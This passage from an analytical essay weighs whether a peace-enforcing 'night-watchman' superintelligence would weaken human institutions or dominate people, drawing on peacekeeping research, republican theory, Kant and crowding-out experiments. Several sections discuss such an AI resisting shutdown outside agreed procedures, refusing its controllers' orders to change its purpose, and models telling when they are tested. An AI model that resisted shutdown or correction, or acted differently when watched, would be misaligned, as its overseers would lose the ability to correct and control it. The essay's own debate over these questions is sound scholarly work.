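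Her comparison of the treaties is more directly relevant to whether institutions decay. The better the two sides protected each other through their own institutions, the less outside help they needed. The 1972 agreement in Sudan gave the south a regional government with its own tax revenue and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The only outside guarantee was a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. In Lebanon in 1958, the parties agreed on little more than a four-member coalition cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed the deal.

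The agreement that ended the war in Rhodesia in 1979 fell between these two. White Rhodesians kept 20% of the seats in the lower house and control of the air force, while black Zimbabweans got elections in which every adult could vote. The rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of them to the camps where the rebels would assemble. The rebels' leader, Robert Mugabe, called this "the really vital element". Walter concludes that outside force gets enemies through the dangerous transition, but that lasting peace also needs institutions in which they share power. If so, a guarantor gives people a reason to build institutions, because good ones let them manage with less protection.

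### Whether peacekeepers reduce violence

*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviews the statistical work and finds a very strong association between peacekeepers and peace, despite the missions' well-known problems. In *Q&A* (Legatis, 2011), Page Fortna said the missions halve the risk that a country returns to war by giving each side more to lose from fighting and more to gain from peace, and by calming its fears about what the other intends. The guarantor in the worked example does much the same.

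In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) estimated the combined effect of preventing wars, containing them, ending them and stopping them from recurring. They then simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under different peacekeeping policies. If the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two thirds less major armed conflict than with no peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer people would have died, at about $1.3 million per life saved. In an account published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they estimated that three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013 if the UN had given up peacekeeping in 2001. The accuracy of these figures depends on the underlying estimate of what peacekeepers achieve.

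That estimate is difficult because the UN chooses where to send troops. Peacekeepers will look less effective than they are if it prefers the worst wars, and more effective if it prefers easy ones. Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, avoided this problem by using the rotation of African countries' seats on the UN Security Council. A seat gives a government more influence over peacekeeping, but the rotation does not depend on how any war is going. The resulting extra peacekeepers reduced civilian deaths in the following month.

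*The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* describes a disagreement over whether peacekeepers protect civilians. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon found that large UN forces with suitable tasks prevent killings of civilians in sub-Saharan Africa, but Kocher examined the same data and found little evidence of any effect.

Studies of joint missions suggest that peacekeeping benefits from having both soldiers who will fight and people who rebuild the state. Global Observatory's *Partnership Peacekeeping Works* (2023) reports, using monthly data from Africa between 1993 and 2018, that battle deaths fell furthest where UN troops served alongside another organisation's force. Kim, Chae and Sandler (2025), in *Do non-UN peacekeeping operations work in conjunction with UN peacekeeping troops*, found that such partnerships also made UN troops better at limiting governments'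 attacks on civilians, but not rebels'. They describe French or other well-equipped forces supplying the firepower while UN staff supervise elections, train police and help set up courts. Some of the best evidence for peacekeeping therefore comes from missions that did far more than a night watchman would.

*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) tested a claim closer to Hobbes's own. Zeng divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and used data from 1994 to 2020 to compare how conflict changed in places that received UN peacekeepers and places that did not. Conflict became less likely where peacekeepers arrived, and the effect lasted. Deaths fell in the short term but rose again after the troops withdrew. Satellite images of lights at night, a common stand-in for economic activity, showed little improvement. This suggests that security alone does not bring prosperity, though night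 lights are a crude measure in villages without electricity. People who expect the peacekeepers to leave also have good reason not to invest, so a guarantor they expected to stay might do better.

### What war does to institutions

Without a guarantor of peace, some countries will go to war, and war damages institutions. People who argue that enforced peace weakens institutions tend to leave this out, because they compare a protected country with an unprotected one that is also at peace.

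Even institutions that survive a war may lose authority while it lasts. Britain's Parliament postponed general elections in both world wars, and the country held none between 1935 and 1945. Ukraine, under martial law, postponed the elections due in 2023 and 2024. The United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps during the Second World War, and its Supreme Court upheld the order that removed them from the West Coast. Britain and the United States gave up most of their wartime powers afterwards, but a government has an excuse to keep such powers if it expects another war soon.

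Civil wars and mass killings also destroy the ability to govern. The Khmer Rouge abolished Cambodia's courts, and only a handful of trained lawyers remained when the regime fell in 1979. Rwanda lost most of its judges in 1994, when many were murdered and others fled. Walter notes that even after a settlement, the new institutions have no track record to reassure anyone. People with little experience of democracy often design them, and former fighters with old loyalties hold the posts.

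The toy model used earlier to illustrate decay can illustrate this damage too. If new officials have to learn from skilled ones, a society that settles all its own disputes has a capacity of 0.75. Suppose a war kills or drives out enough people to halve that. The society then needs about fifteen years to get back to nine tenths of its old level. If such a war comes every T years, average capacity over the long run is:

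0.75 × (1 − 4.6/T)

A guarantor that takes over a tenth of disputes, and prevents all such wars, leaves capacity at 0.72. A society without a guarantor does better than that only if it can go more than about 125 years between wars. If the guarantor takes over half of all disputes, capacity settles at 0.50, and the society does better alone as long as the wars are more than 14 years apart. The numbers are still invented, but they show why a guarantor's scope matters so much. A narrow one can justify the lost practice by preventing a rare catastrophe, while a broad one has to prevent frequent wars. (Some scholars believe that war also builds states, which would offset part of the damage.)

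### Time to deliberate

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman hopes that enforced peace would create the conditions for a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what they value before making choices they can't undo. He sees the night watchman, the AI that enforces the peace, as a transition. Countries might go on to form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and the watchman would allow this as long as nobody used coercion. Neyman once thought of drafting a constitution for such a government, but now expects people to settle such questions with the help of AI advisers far smarter than he is. Without the watchman, governments might make many of the same decisions within a year or two, in the middle of an arms race.

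One reader of the post suggested that enforced peace might also make it easier to prevent gradual disempowerment, because states would be under less pressure to compete economically. The reader did not elaborate, but consider a country that insists on human judges and officials. It may grow more slowly than a rival that automates them. At present this could be dangerous, because a richer rival can afford a stronger army. If invasion were impossible, slower growth would cost the country only income, and its voters might accept that to keep human judges.

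The same reasoning applies more strongly to armed forces. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who lets software choose the targets, so neither side can safely keep people in charge unless the other does too. This is another commitment problem, and a guarantor that made attacks futile would remove it.

Other pressures to automate would remain. Companies would still replace staff with machines to undercut each other, and countries would still compete for investment and skilled workers. Governments might also shift their rivalry to areas where the guarantor did not intervene. The reader who raised disempowerment also worried that the United States or China might use a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture, and that the night watchman would have trouble telling legitimate influence from illegitimate. A government that feared such a campaign might let machines control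 what its citizens see and read, even without a threat of invasion.

People might also not use the extra time well. Hobbes argued that industry and law are impossible without security, but it doesn't follow that security will produce them. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a former UN Secretary-General, believed that peacekeeping creates opportunities to make peace, but *Peacekeeping*, an article in a Yale journal, describes this as closer to wishful thinking than reality. In Zimbabwe, the settlement that British troops helped secure gave the majority the vote, but Mugabe, who won the first election, held power for 37 years. The case for enforced peace still needs evidence that people who were safe from attack went on to negotiate, run their own courts and replace their leaders more often than similar people without a guarantor.

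## The case that people ruled this way do not govern themselves, decay or not

Some philosophers would object to a guarantor even if evidence showed that people under it negotiated, ran their courts and replaced their leaders as well as anyone. They hold that people govern themselves only if nobody can overrule them at will, so a country with excellent institutions might still not govern itself. Mill opposed even a good despot because of what despotism would do to its subjects, but these philosophers would object even if the subjects flourished.

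### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit asks readers to imagine a slave whose kind master never gives an order and lets him live as he pleases. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even though nobody interferes with him, because he can do as he likes only while the master stays kind, and he would be wise to keep the master happy. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". Philosophers call this the republican view of freedom, after the Roman republic.

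Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Even wise, well-meant interference is arbitrary in this sense if the people affected have no reliable control over it. A tax office takes people's money, but in a working democracy it doesn't dominate them, because they can challenge the bill in court and vote out the government that set the tax.

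The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers ever took control, they might, with luck, keep people as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would still be pets even if their owner were kind. He holds that people are free under a government only if it has to justify itself to them and they can stop it when they are unconvinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. A friendly superintelligence might consult people about everything, but they could not overthrow it. Sparrow adds that people would be free only if the machine were unable to harm them, so a promise that it would never want to is not enough.

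The night watchman looks much like the kindly master. It could disarm any state, and it would resist attempts to shut it down outside the agreed procedures. It would leave taxes and schools alone, but the kindly master also leaves the slave alone. Some advocates accept this. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a night-watchman AI on every spacecraft sent to settle another star, with unchallengeable power over the colony. It concedes that the plan is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom and self-determination.

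### Kant against universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant wanted permanent peace among states but didn't want a single ruler to impose it. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on the subject, he granted that a world of independent states is itself a state of war, but he still preferred it to merging them under one superior power. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle "the seeds of the good" and then fall into anarchy. A despot's peace, he wrote, comes from weakening everyone and lies in the "burial ground of freedom". He hoped instead for a peace that came from trade, growing agreement on principles, and a balance among states in lively competition.

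Kant's prediction of anarchy assumes a ruler who loses control far from the capital. A superintelligence that could watch the whole world would not have this problem. That removes one of his reasons against universal monarchy, but also the most likely way for one to end. His complaint about weakness applies more directly, since no state could resist a night watchman. The proposal is otherwise closer to what he wanted, because countries would keep their own laws, languages and religions and could compete in everything except war. Kant also allowed that a federation might prevent hostilities between states. A night watchman created by treaty would start out much like a federation, except that no member could leave on its own.

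### Rulers and ruled with comparable minds

Kant and Pettit were writing about human rulers. Tony Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of government depend on this more than anyone has noticed. They assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds, so that a citizen who tries hard enough can follow a judge's reasons or tell when an official is abusing a power.

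Rost imagines a "bounded superintelligent authority", an AI far more capable than any human institution. A constitution confines it to one field, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI, and must reauthorise it at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. People would have more control under this arrangement than under Neyman's night watchman, which would need no regular renewal. Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions, first applying each one to a human institution or a simpler machine.

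| Dimension | What it requires | Existing comparison | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can understand and assess the reasons for its decisions | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and face consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
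| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

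The AI's rule would lack legitimacy because people couldn't follow its reasoning. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but only as advice and with written warnings, because its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help with reasoning too complex for any human mind. Rost expects a superintelligence to reason that way, because an AI limited to thoughts people can follow would lose the advantage that justified appointing it. If better tools can translate the reasoning into terms people understand, Rost accepts that the lack of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

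People ruled by an AI are not free from domination, for much the same reason that Sparrow gives. When a human institution dominates people, they can rewrite its mandate or replace its officials. An AI's domination comes from the gap in ability between it and the people it rules, and no reform of the institution would close that gap.

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level of government that can handle them. Rost expects the AI's limits to erode even if it never breaks a rule. Legislatures impressed by its results would give it more work. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because it had succeeded. Human institutions also find such limits hard to enforce. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a draft European law on workers' collective action went beyond the EU's proper role. The European Commission withdrew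 the draft, but said it did so because the draft lacked political support, not because the parliaments were right.

Rule by a single AI is not resilient, because the whole system fails if that AI does. Rost thinks several AIs that check each other might fix this, and independent courts might enforce the limits on their powers.

Accountability and corrigibility narrowly fall outside the list of four. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can see what inflation is doing and replace its governor. But overseers could understand, question and punish a superintelligence's conduct only if they could judge its work, so if they lost that ability, all three checks would fail at once. As for corrigibility, the Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up his powers after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who could have punished him for keeping them.

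Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler, and replies that they aren't biased because they give mixed results for human institutions. But a test can distinguish well between human institutions and still be one that no superintelligence could pass. Rost argues more convincingly that the ruler's failures to meet these standards show what democratic theory has been assuming, and that anyone who wants a superhuman guarantor has to say what would replace it.

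### A guarantor that only stops wars

A guarantor confined to stopping wars would avoid some of these failures. Anyone can see whether an army has crossed a border, so people could judge much of the guarantor's record without understanding its reasoning. Rost suggests confining any such authority to areas where people can judge it by results. Rost's companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as those they inspect. People could likewise use satellites to check a guarantor's account of troop movements.

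It would be harder to check whether the guarantor had been right to act early. If the night watchman destroyed Russian weapons because it was sure Russia would invade Poland the next day, the invasion wouldn't happen, and outsiders might never know whether it would have. The night watchman would also have to judge other AI systems in order to stop rival superintelligences. Rost points out that tests can show that an AI has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and that recent models can tell with up to 80% accuracy when they are being tested. If the night watchman shut down a country's AI project as too dangerous, that country might have no way to verify the claim.

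Narrow duties do even less to prevent domination. A machine strong enough to disarm every army could do many other things, and its short list of duties protects people only as long as it keeps to the list. Rost's argument is therefore weak against the legitimacy of a guarantor that stops visible invasions, but much stronger on domination and on any duty whose results people can't observe.

### Trusting what nobody can check

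People may also stop checking an authority as its abilities increasingly exceed their own. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper about deference to AI, describes a theory on which a rational person treats someone as an authority if that someone is more likely to reach the right answer. On a stricter version, the authority's judgment replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A superintelligence would be more likely than people to be right about nearly everything. By this logic, people should trust it most on the questions where they would be least able to notice a mistake.

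The paper reports that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them against the source. This is weak evidence about war and peace, since a bad summary seldom harms the reader much. But governments might have even less reason to check a guarantor that had kept the peace for decades. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a new kind of political actor, suggests that authority tends to shift towards whoever promises stability in a crisis.

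Such trust could also collapse. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct, and *The Digital Gorilla* calls apparent neutrality and efficiency "brittle foundations" for authority. People might rely on a guarantor for thirty years, turn against it after one baffling decision, and find that nobody is still able to challenge it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that approval procedures protect people only if the reviewers have enough information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice. Decay would make domination harder to escape, although people can be dominated without it.

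### What replaces war as the last resort

One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raised a more practical worry. States now negotiate knowing that either side could go to war if the talks fail. If war becomes impossible, whatever happens instead when talks fail will shape every deal.

Negotiators call this fallback a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Eisen explains in *The Best Alternative to a Negotiated Agreement (BATNA)* that a party can carry out its BATNA without the other side's involvement, and that a good negotiator tries to improve their own and worsen their opponent's. Suppose states A and B again dispute territory worth 100 and would each lose 10 by fighting, but A now wins 70% of the time whoever attacks first. A can expect 60 from a war and B can expect 20. A deal saves the 20 they would lose by fighting, and if they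 split that saving equally, A gets 70 and B gets 30.

Once a guarantor rules out war, the result depends on what the founders replace war with. In the second row below, A holds 40 of the territory, B holds 60, and each loses 5 from a continuing stalemate. In the third, a court divides the territory equally, and each loses 5 from the court case.

| If talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | Deal if they share the saving equally |
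|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 20 | A 70, B 30 |
| Stalemate | 35 | 55 | A 40, B 60 |
| Court | 45 | 45 | A 50, B 50 |

A gets 20 or 30 less than it would have before, even though the guarantor has not judged this dispute. The reader thought existing property rights without war could be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but saw no obvious equivalent for things nobody owns yet, such as resources in space. Powerful states might reject any version that left them worse off than they expect to be without a guarantor. Another reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Neyman hoped to leave the hardest questions to wiser people later, but the founders might have to answer some of them to get the treaty signed.

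States would also look for other ways to hurt each other. Kenkel and Schram (2023) quote General Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2016 that thinking only in terms of peace or conflict was "insufficient" against rivals who avoid America's strengths. If war were impossible, states could fall back on sanctions, cyberattacks and cutting off gas supplies. Wherever the line between hard bargaining and extortion fell, it would favour some countries over others.

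The same problem affects any negotiation over ending the guarantee. If the talks fail, the guarantor stays, so a state that benefits from the arrangement can refuse to end it or demand large concessions for agreeing. Under Neyman's rules, the major powers would have to reach a consensus to retire the night watchman, and one satisfied power could therefore keep everyone else under it.

This is a good argument for choosing the fallback carefully, but it doesn't show that war is a better fallback. War favors whoever has the strongest army, and nobody in a small country agreed to that rule either. States can also settle disputes when war isn't realistic. The allies Canada and Denmark divided Hans Island, a barren rock, in 2022 after nearly fifty years of disagreement, though neither had much at stake.

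### Replies to the charge of domination

Most countries already live under powers they can't control. Rost calls the nuclear order a case of structural domination, because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons while prohibiting other countries from acquiring them. For a small state beside a large one, a night watchman might reduce domination overall, since the neighbour could no longer invade at will. The United States and China would lose more, because no one can dictate to them now. But small states can currently play great powers off against each other or wait for one to decline, and neither tactic would work against a night watchman with no rivals.

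Military strength may also be less useful for ruling people than Sparrow supposes. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy would survive only "by the grace of" whoever controls superintelligence. A reader replied that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't establish stable governments there. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so a machine that could destroy tanks but not run a country would dominate people less than one that could do both. But a superintelligence would probably be much better than an occupying army at persuasion and administration.

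Governments could also consent to the guarantor and keep the power to amend its duties. Consent alone does not satisfy republicans, since someone who agrees to become a slave is still a slave, and people born later would not have agreed to it. The power to amend is a better answer, because Pettit thinks power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest it. But an amendment works only if the AI obeys it. Human constitutions depend on obedience too, since any army could overthrow its government if enough soldiers wanted to. A coup, though, needs thousands of people to cooperate, any of whom may refuse, while a single AI could disobey without anyone's help.

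Making the guarantor easy to correct also makes it easier to misuse. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out that an AI meant to protect democracy from the AI's own controllers would have to refuse some of their orders, including orders to change its purpose. Its designers would then be unable to fix their mistakes, and the machine would dominate the people it governs. But if people could easily amend it, whoever captured the amendment process would control a machine that can disarm the world.

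The bluntest reply is that domination is better than death. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument would also give people reason to hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere in their lives and nobody could stop him. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop atrocities, which may be less than complete freedom. Parents have power over their children that the children can't check, and few people think this makes parenthood wrong. Sparrow concedes that people might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pet, but wants them to see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

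Luck's argument is strongest when applied to aggressors. If uncontrolled interference is the only way to stop a state committing genocide, that state has a weak complaint. But a guarantor would have the same power over Switzerland, whose complaint is much stronger. The case for accepting domination therefore depends on how likely a catastrophic war is without it, and on whether treaties, inspections or alliances could prevent that war with less domination. Domination must then be weighed against lives, and Pettit's argument provides no way to decide how much it should count.

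### Where the three positions part

Facts about courts and parliaments can't show whether a slave with a kindly master is free, because that depends on what freedom means. But several disagreements between those who fear decay, those who expect institutions to grow, and those who object to domination do turn on evidence:

- **Does outside enforcement displace local ways of keeping the peace?** Taylor expects people to stop settling their own quarrels once officials will do it. Walter's civil wars suggest that a guarantee can give enemies a reason to build institutions together.
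- **Do leaders keep bargaining under protection?** A guarantor might make compromise safe enough to try, or make deadlock cheap enough to live with.
- **What survives when the guarantor leaves?** Lasting damage would support the fear of decay. The answer also matters to republicans, because people who can manage without a guarantor are in a better position to dismiss it.
- **Do states need the threat of attack?** Kant believed that war had forced people to form states and submit to laws. If states still need that pressure to stay capable, even a guarantor that left domestic politics alone would weaken them.
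- **Would an AI differ from human guarantors?** Empires and peacekeepers run short of money or patience and go home, and the people they protect can usually understand what they are doing. Sparrow and Rost are worried about a guarantor that might never leave and that nobody could fully understand.

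## Whether outside enforcement displaces local ways of settling disputes

Taylor thought that people who can call the police stop settling their own quarrels, but he admitted that he could prove little of it. Economists and political scientists have since tested the idea on villagers, city dwellers and students. They have found examples of both crowding out, where outside enforcement weakens people's own rule-keeping and institutions, and crowding in, where it strengthens them.

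### A kingdom and its neighbours

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the early seventeenth century, an outsider named Shyaam overthrew a local chief and united the surrounding villages into one state. It developed professional officials, taxes, a police force and a council that could veto the king's orders. Relatives still settled minor disputes at public meetings, but serious ones went to panels of judges, and the loser could appeal up to a supreme court.

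The kingdom expanded until it reached three rivers. The Lele lived across one of them. They traced their origins to the same ancestor as the core Kuba peoples, had arrived in the same migration and spoke a related language, but they never had a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas found nobody in a Lele village who could give orders and expect others to obey. Quarrels and violence were also more common among the Lele than in the kingdom. Because the rivers largely determined who came under the state, comparing the two peoples is close to a natural experiment.

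*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the kingdom still influenced how people behave. In 2013 and 2014 the researchers recruited 499 people in the city of Kananga whose families came from the kingdom or just outside it. Of these, 80 were Kuba, 44 were Lele and the rest belonged to other neighbouring groups. Because they all lived under the same police and courts, differences in their behaviour were more likely to come from their upbringing.

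In one game, each player sat alone in a tent with two envelopes, a die with three black sides and three white, and thirty 100-franc notes, worth two to three days' wages in all. Before each roll, the player silently chose which colour meant "me" and which meant the other party, who might be a stranger or the provincial government. The player then put a note in the envelope of whoever's colour came up. Nobody else knew the player's choice, so nobody could catch an individual cheating. An honest group would give away about half its notes, but the players gave away a third. The Kuba gave away about one note fewer than everyone else, and about one and a half fewer than the Lele.

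In another game, players privately divided ten notes between themselves and someone else, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Players could make sure they got some money by hiding a few notes in a pocket. Ten percent of the Kuba stole this way at least once, compared with 3.8% of the others.

Lowes and colleagues explain the difference with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. In the model, parents want their children to behave well, but teaching them to dislike cheating takes effort. If the courts will make even a dishonest child behave, parents have less reason to make that effort, and later generations grow up with weaker scruples. The researchers asked people which qualities children should learn at home. Kuba parents chose fewer of the four qualities most related to following rules, such as obedience and responsibility. The gap was 8 percentage points compared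 with everyone else and 16 compared with the Lele. There was no clear difference for qualities such as imagination and independence.

If this is right, the kingdom's courts weakened people's scruples because the courts were effective. It would also be atrophy rather than free-riding, since the kingdom lost its independence to Belgian colonial rule more than a century ago and the scruples still haven't returned.

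The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap. The results were similar among people born in the city, which suggests the gap did not arise because less honest Kuba were more likely to move there. The Kuba also did not seem to care less about the other players, since they were as generous as anyone in a game where players gave money away. They showed no sign of understanding the rules better or trusting the researchers less. Their ancestral villages had similar farmland to the others, but were nearer to colonial railways and further from power stations. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for these differences, for income, and for people's views of Joseph Mobutu, the country's former dictator.

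The sample is small, though. Ten percent of 80 Kuba is eight people, and before adjustments Kuba ancestry accounts for only about 1% of the variation in either game. The study also measures honesty in private, which is different from the ability to settle a dispute. The Lele cheated less in the tents, but Douglas had found their villages more violent. And the researchers could not separate the effect of the courts from that of the taxes, the police or the kingdom's prosperity.

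Tabellini's model doesn't always predict crowding out. Lowes and colleagues mention in a footnote that enforcement aimed at dealings between "distant" people gives parents more reason to teach good values. They set that version aside because the Kuba courts handled disputes within one society. A guarantor that kept the peace only between countries would be closer to the distant case.

### Villages that worked for the state

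Vietnam's long history of strong government had the opposite result. *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) studies the legacy of Dai Viet, the state that ruled the north and gradually expanded southward. Dai Viet told each village how much tax and how many soldiers it owed, and the village decided who would pay and who would serve. Villages also kept land and population registers and looked after public works. From 1461, the men of each village elected the council that ran all this. In the Khmer empire, which held the far south, villages had no official role. Peasants paid a local landowner for protection, and he passed a share up to a more powerful patron.

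In 1698 Dai Viet brought the area around present-day Ho Chi Minh City under its village system. Political trouble in Dai Viet and the neighbouring state delayed the next expansion for more than a century. Land just west of the 1698 boundary came under the village system only a few decades before the French arrived and abolished it everywhere. Dell and colleagues compared places close to the boundary on either side, assuming they would have turned out alike if Dai Viet had reached them at the same time.

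During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese officials collected regular reports on nearly all of South Vietnam's 18,000 hamlets. According to these reports, between 1969 and 1973 people on the side that Dai Viet had organised earlier were nearly twice as likely to take part in local civic organisations as people on the other side. They were also more likely to attend local government meetings, join self-defence forces and help needy households through their organisations. Their village committees had fewer vacant posts and were more likely to collect taxes. Household consumption there is about a third higher today.

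Wartime officials had reasons to exaggerate progress, but that would bias the comparison only if they did so more on one side of the boundary. The fighting was similar on both sides, and leaving out Ho Chi Minh City barely changed the results. People in the older Dai Viet villages had a lower opinion of the national government, so they were not simply more obedient to authority.

Dell and colleagues conclude that the state increased cooperation, and that this cooperation outlived the state by more than a century. This contradicts the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that strong states suppress civic life and gave the Norman kingdom in southern Italy as an example.

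### Why the results might differ

One possible reason is that Dai Viet gave villages quotas to meet, so villagers had to negotiate each year over how to share the burden. The Kuba state had its own officials, who took over serious disputes from relatives and neighbours. If this explanation is right, the strength of the state matters less than whether it uses local bodies or does their work for them.

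The two studies can't confirm this, because they make different comparisons. The Lele had no state, whereas the villages west of the Vietnamese boundary had lived under a different kind of state and later spent a few decades under Dai Viet's. The Kuba government also left small disputes to families. The studies measured different behaviour too, and someone who attended every village meeting could still take money dishonestly in a tent.

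Experiments suggest that a rule's effect on trust and cooperation depends on who makes it. According to *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of this research, laws imposed by an outsider tend to weaken people's motivation to trust each other, whereas laws they adopt by referendum tend to make them more cooperative. Dai Viet's villagers fall between these cases, since they had no vote on the quota but elected the people who had to meet it.

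The Vietnamese case is less encouraging for a night-watchman AI than it may seem, because Dai Viet built up its villages by making demands that villagers could meet only by organising. The night watchman would leave communities alone. A guarantor that demanded nothing of people would take away little of their practice at working together, but it wouldn't give them any more.

### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

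People may also respond differently to a court that rarely enforces a contract than to one that nearly always does. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested this with 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard. The instructions used neutral language, but the players were in much the same position as a client and a contractor.

The client decides whether to offer a contract. If the client doesn't, each gets 50 cents. If the contractor honours the contract, each gets $1.50. If the contractor breaks it, chance decides whether a court steps in. If the court does, the client still gets $1.50 and the contractor gets $1.20 after legal costs. If it doesn't, the client gets 20 cents and the contractor gets $2.50. The following table shows each player's expected payoff at the three levels of enforcement in the experiment.

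| Chance that the court enforces the contract | Contractor's expected payoff from breaking it | Client's expected payoff from a contractor who breaks it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (weak) | $2.37 | $0.33 | Clients deal only with people they trust |
| 50% (medium) | $1.85 | $0.85 | Clients deal with anyone, and cheats do best |
| 90% (strong) | $1.33 | $1.37 | Contractors have no reason to cheat |

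With weak enforcement, a client who deals with a cheat does worse than one who makes no deal, so clients choose carefully and a reputation for honesty wins business. With medium enforcement, clients can expect more than 50 cents even from a cheat, so they stop caring whom they deal with. Honest contractors then earn less than dishonest ones, and Bohnet and colleagues expect honesty to die out. With strong enforcement, contractors keep their agreements whether or not they are honest. At these payoffs, the harmful middle range is a chance of enforcement between about 23% and 77%.

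The first three rounds fit this pattern. Among players who met a new partner each time, contractors honoured 86% of contracts under strong enforcement, 32% under medium and 51% under weak. Clients offered contracts almost every time under medium enforcement, although most contractors then cheated them.

Everyone played the last six rounds under weak enforcement. The share of contracts that contractors honoured rose from 41% in the fourth round to 77% in the ninth. For one group of 28, which had started with strong enforcement, a reliable enforcer suddenly became unreliable in the fourth round. Contractors in that group honoured only 2 of 9 contracts in that round, down from 12 of 14 in the round before, but by the last round they honoured 8 of 10. The whole session took only about 45 minutes, so these changes more likely reflect players learning how the others play than a change in their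 character.

The paper's title overstates what the experiment found. Under weak enforcement, many clients protected themselves by making no deal. Even in the last round, only 26 of the 69 pairs (38%) completed a contract, compared with 86% under strong enforcement. Nobody played more than three rounds with strong enforcement, so the experiment can't show whether strong enforcement would have done any harm over time. The results are better evidence against enforcement that is strong enough to make people careless but too weak to deter cheats.

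A night watchman would presumably stop nearly every invasion, so its enforcement against invasion falls in the strong range. Neyman also wants it to prevent extortion and underhanded negotiation, which are much harder to detect. If the watchman caught about half of these cases, governments might become less careful and deal with partners they would otherwise have avoided.

Weak enforcement can do harm too, as a study from Colombia shows. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran an experiment in three rural villages. Groups of eight played a game about gathering firewood from a forest. Each person earned more by spending more time there, but the resulting erosion spoiled everyone's water. The players faced a similar problem in real life. After the groups had played several rounds without talking, the researchers let some of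 them discuss the problem between rounds. Other groups got a rule limiting each person's time in the forest to the amount that was best for the group, with a fine for breaking it and a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round.

The groups that talked did better than the groups with the rule, even though nobody could punish them for breaking their promises. People under the rule held back at first but then became more selfish. They seem to have begun thinking about whether they would get caught instead of what was fair to their neighbours.

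A 1 in 16 chance is even lower than the chance of enforcement in Bohnet's weak-enforcement condition, where honesty recovered. It may have recovered there because clients could refuse to deal with people they distrusted, which rewarded the trustworthy. Villagers who share a forest can't stop a greedy neighbour from using it, so restraint earns them nothing unless others join in. Countries that share a river or an atmosphere face the same problem. Talking may also explain part of the gap in Colombia, since the groups with the rule had no chance to agree on anything among themselves.

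Trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, a laboratory study that varied both. People with better ways to enforce an agreement still have to believe that the other side will respond well. Without that belief, they may stay in a bad pattern even though a better one has become possible. Walter's work on civil wars suggests something similar, because a guarantee of safety helped only enemies who could agree on how to share power.

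### Peacekeepers and chiefs in Liberia

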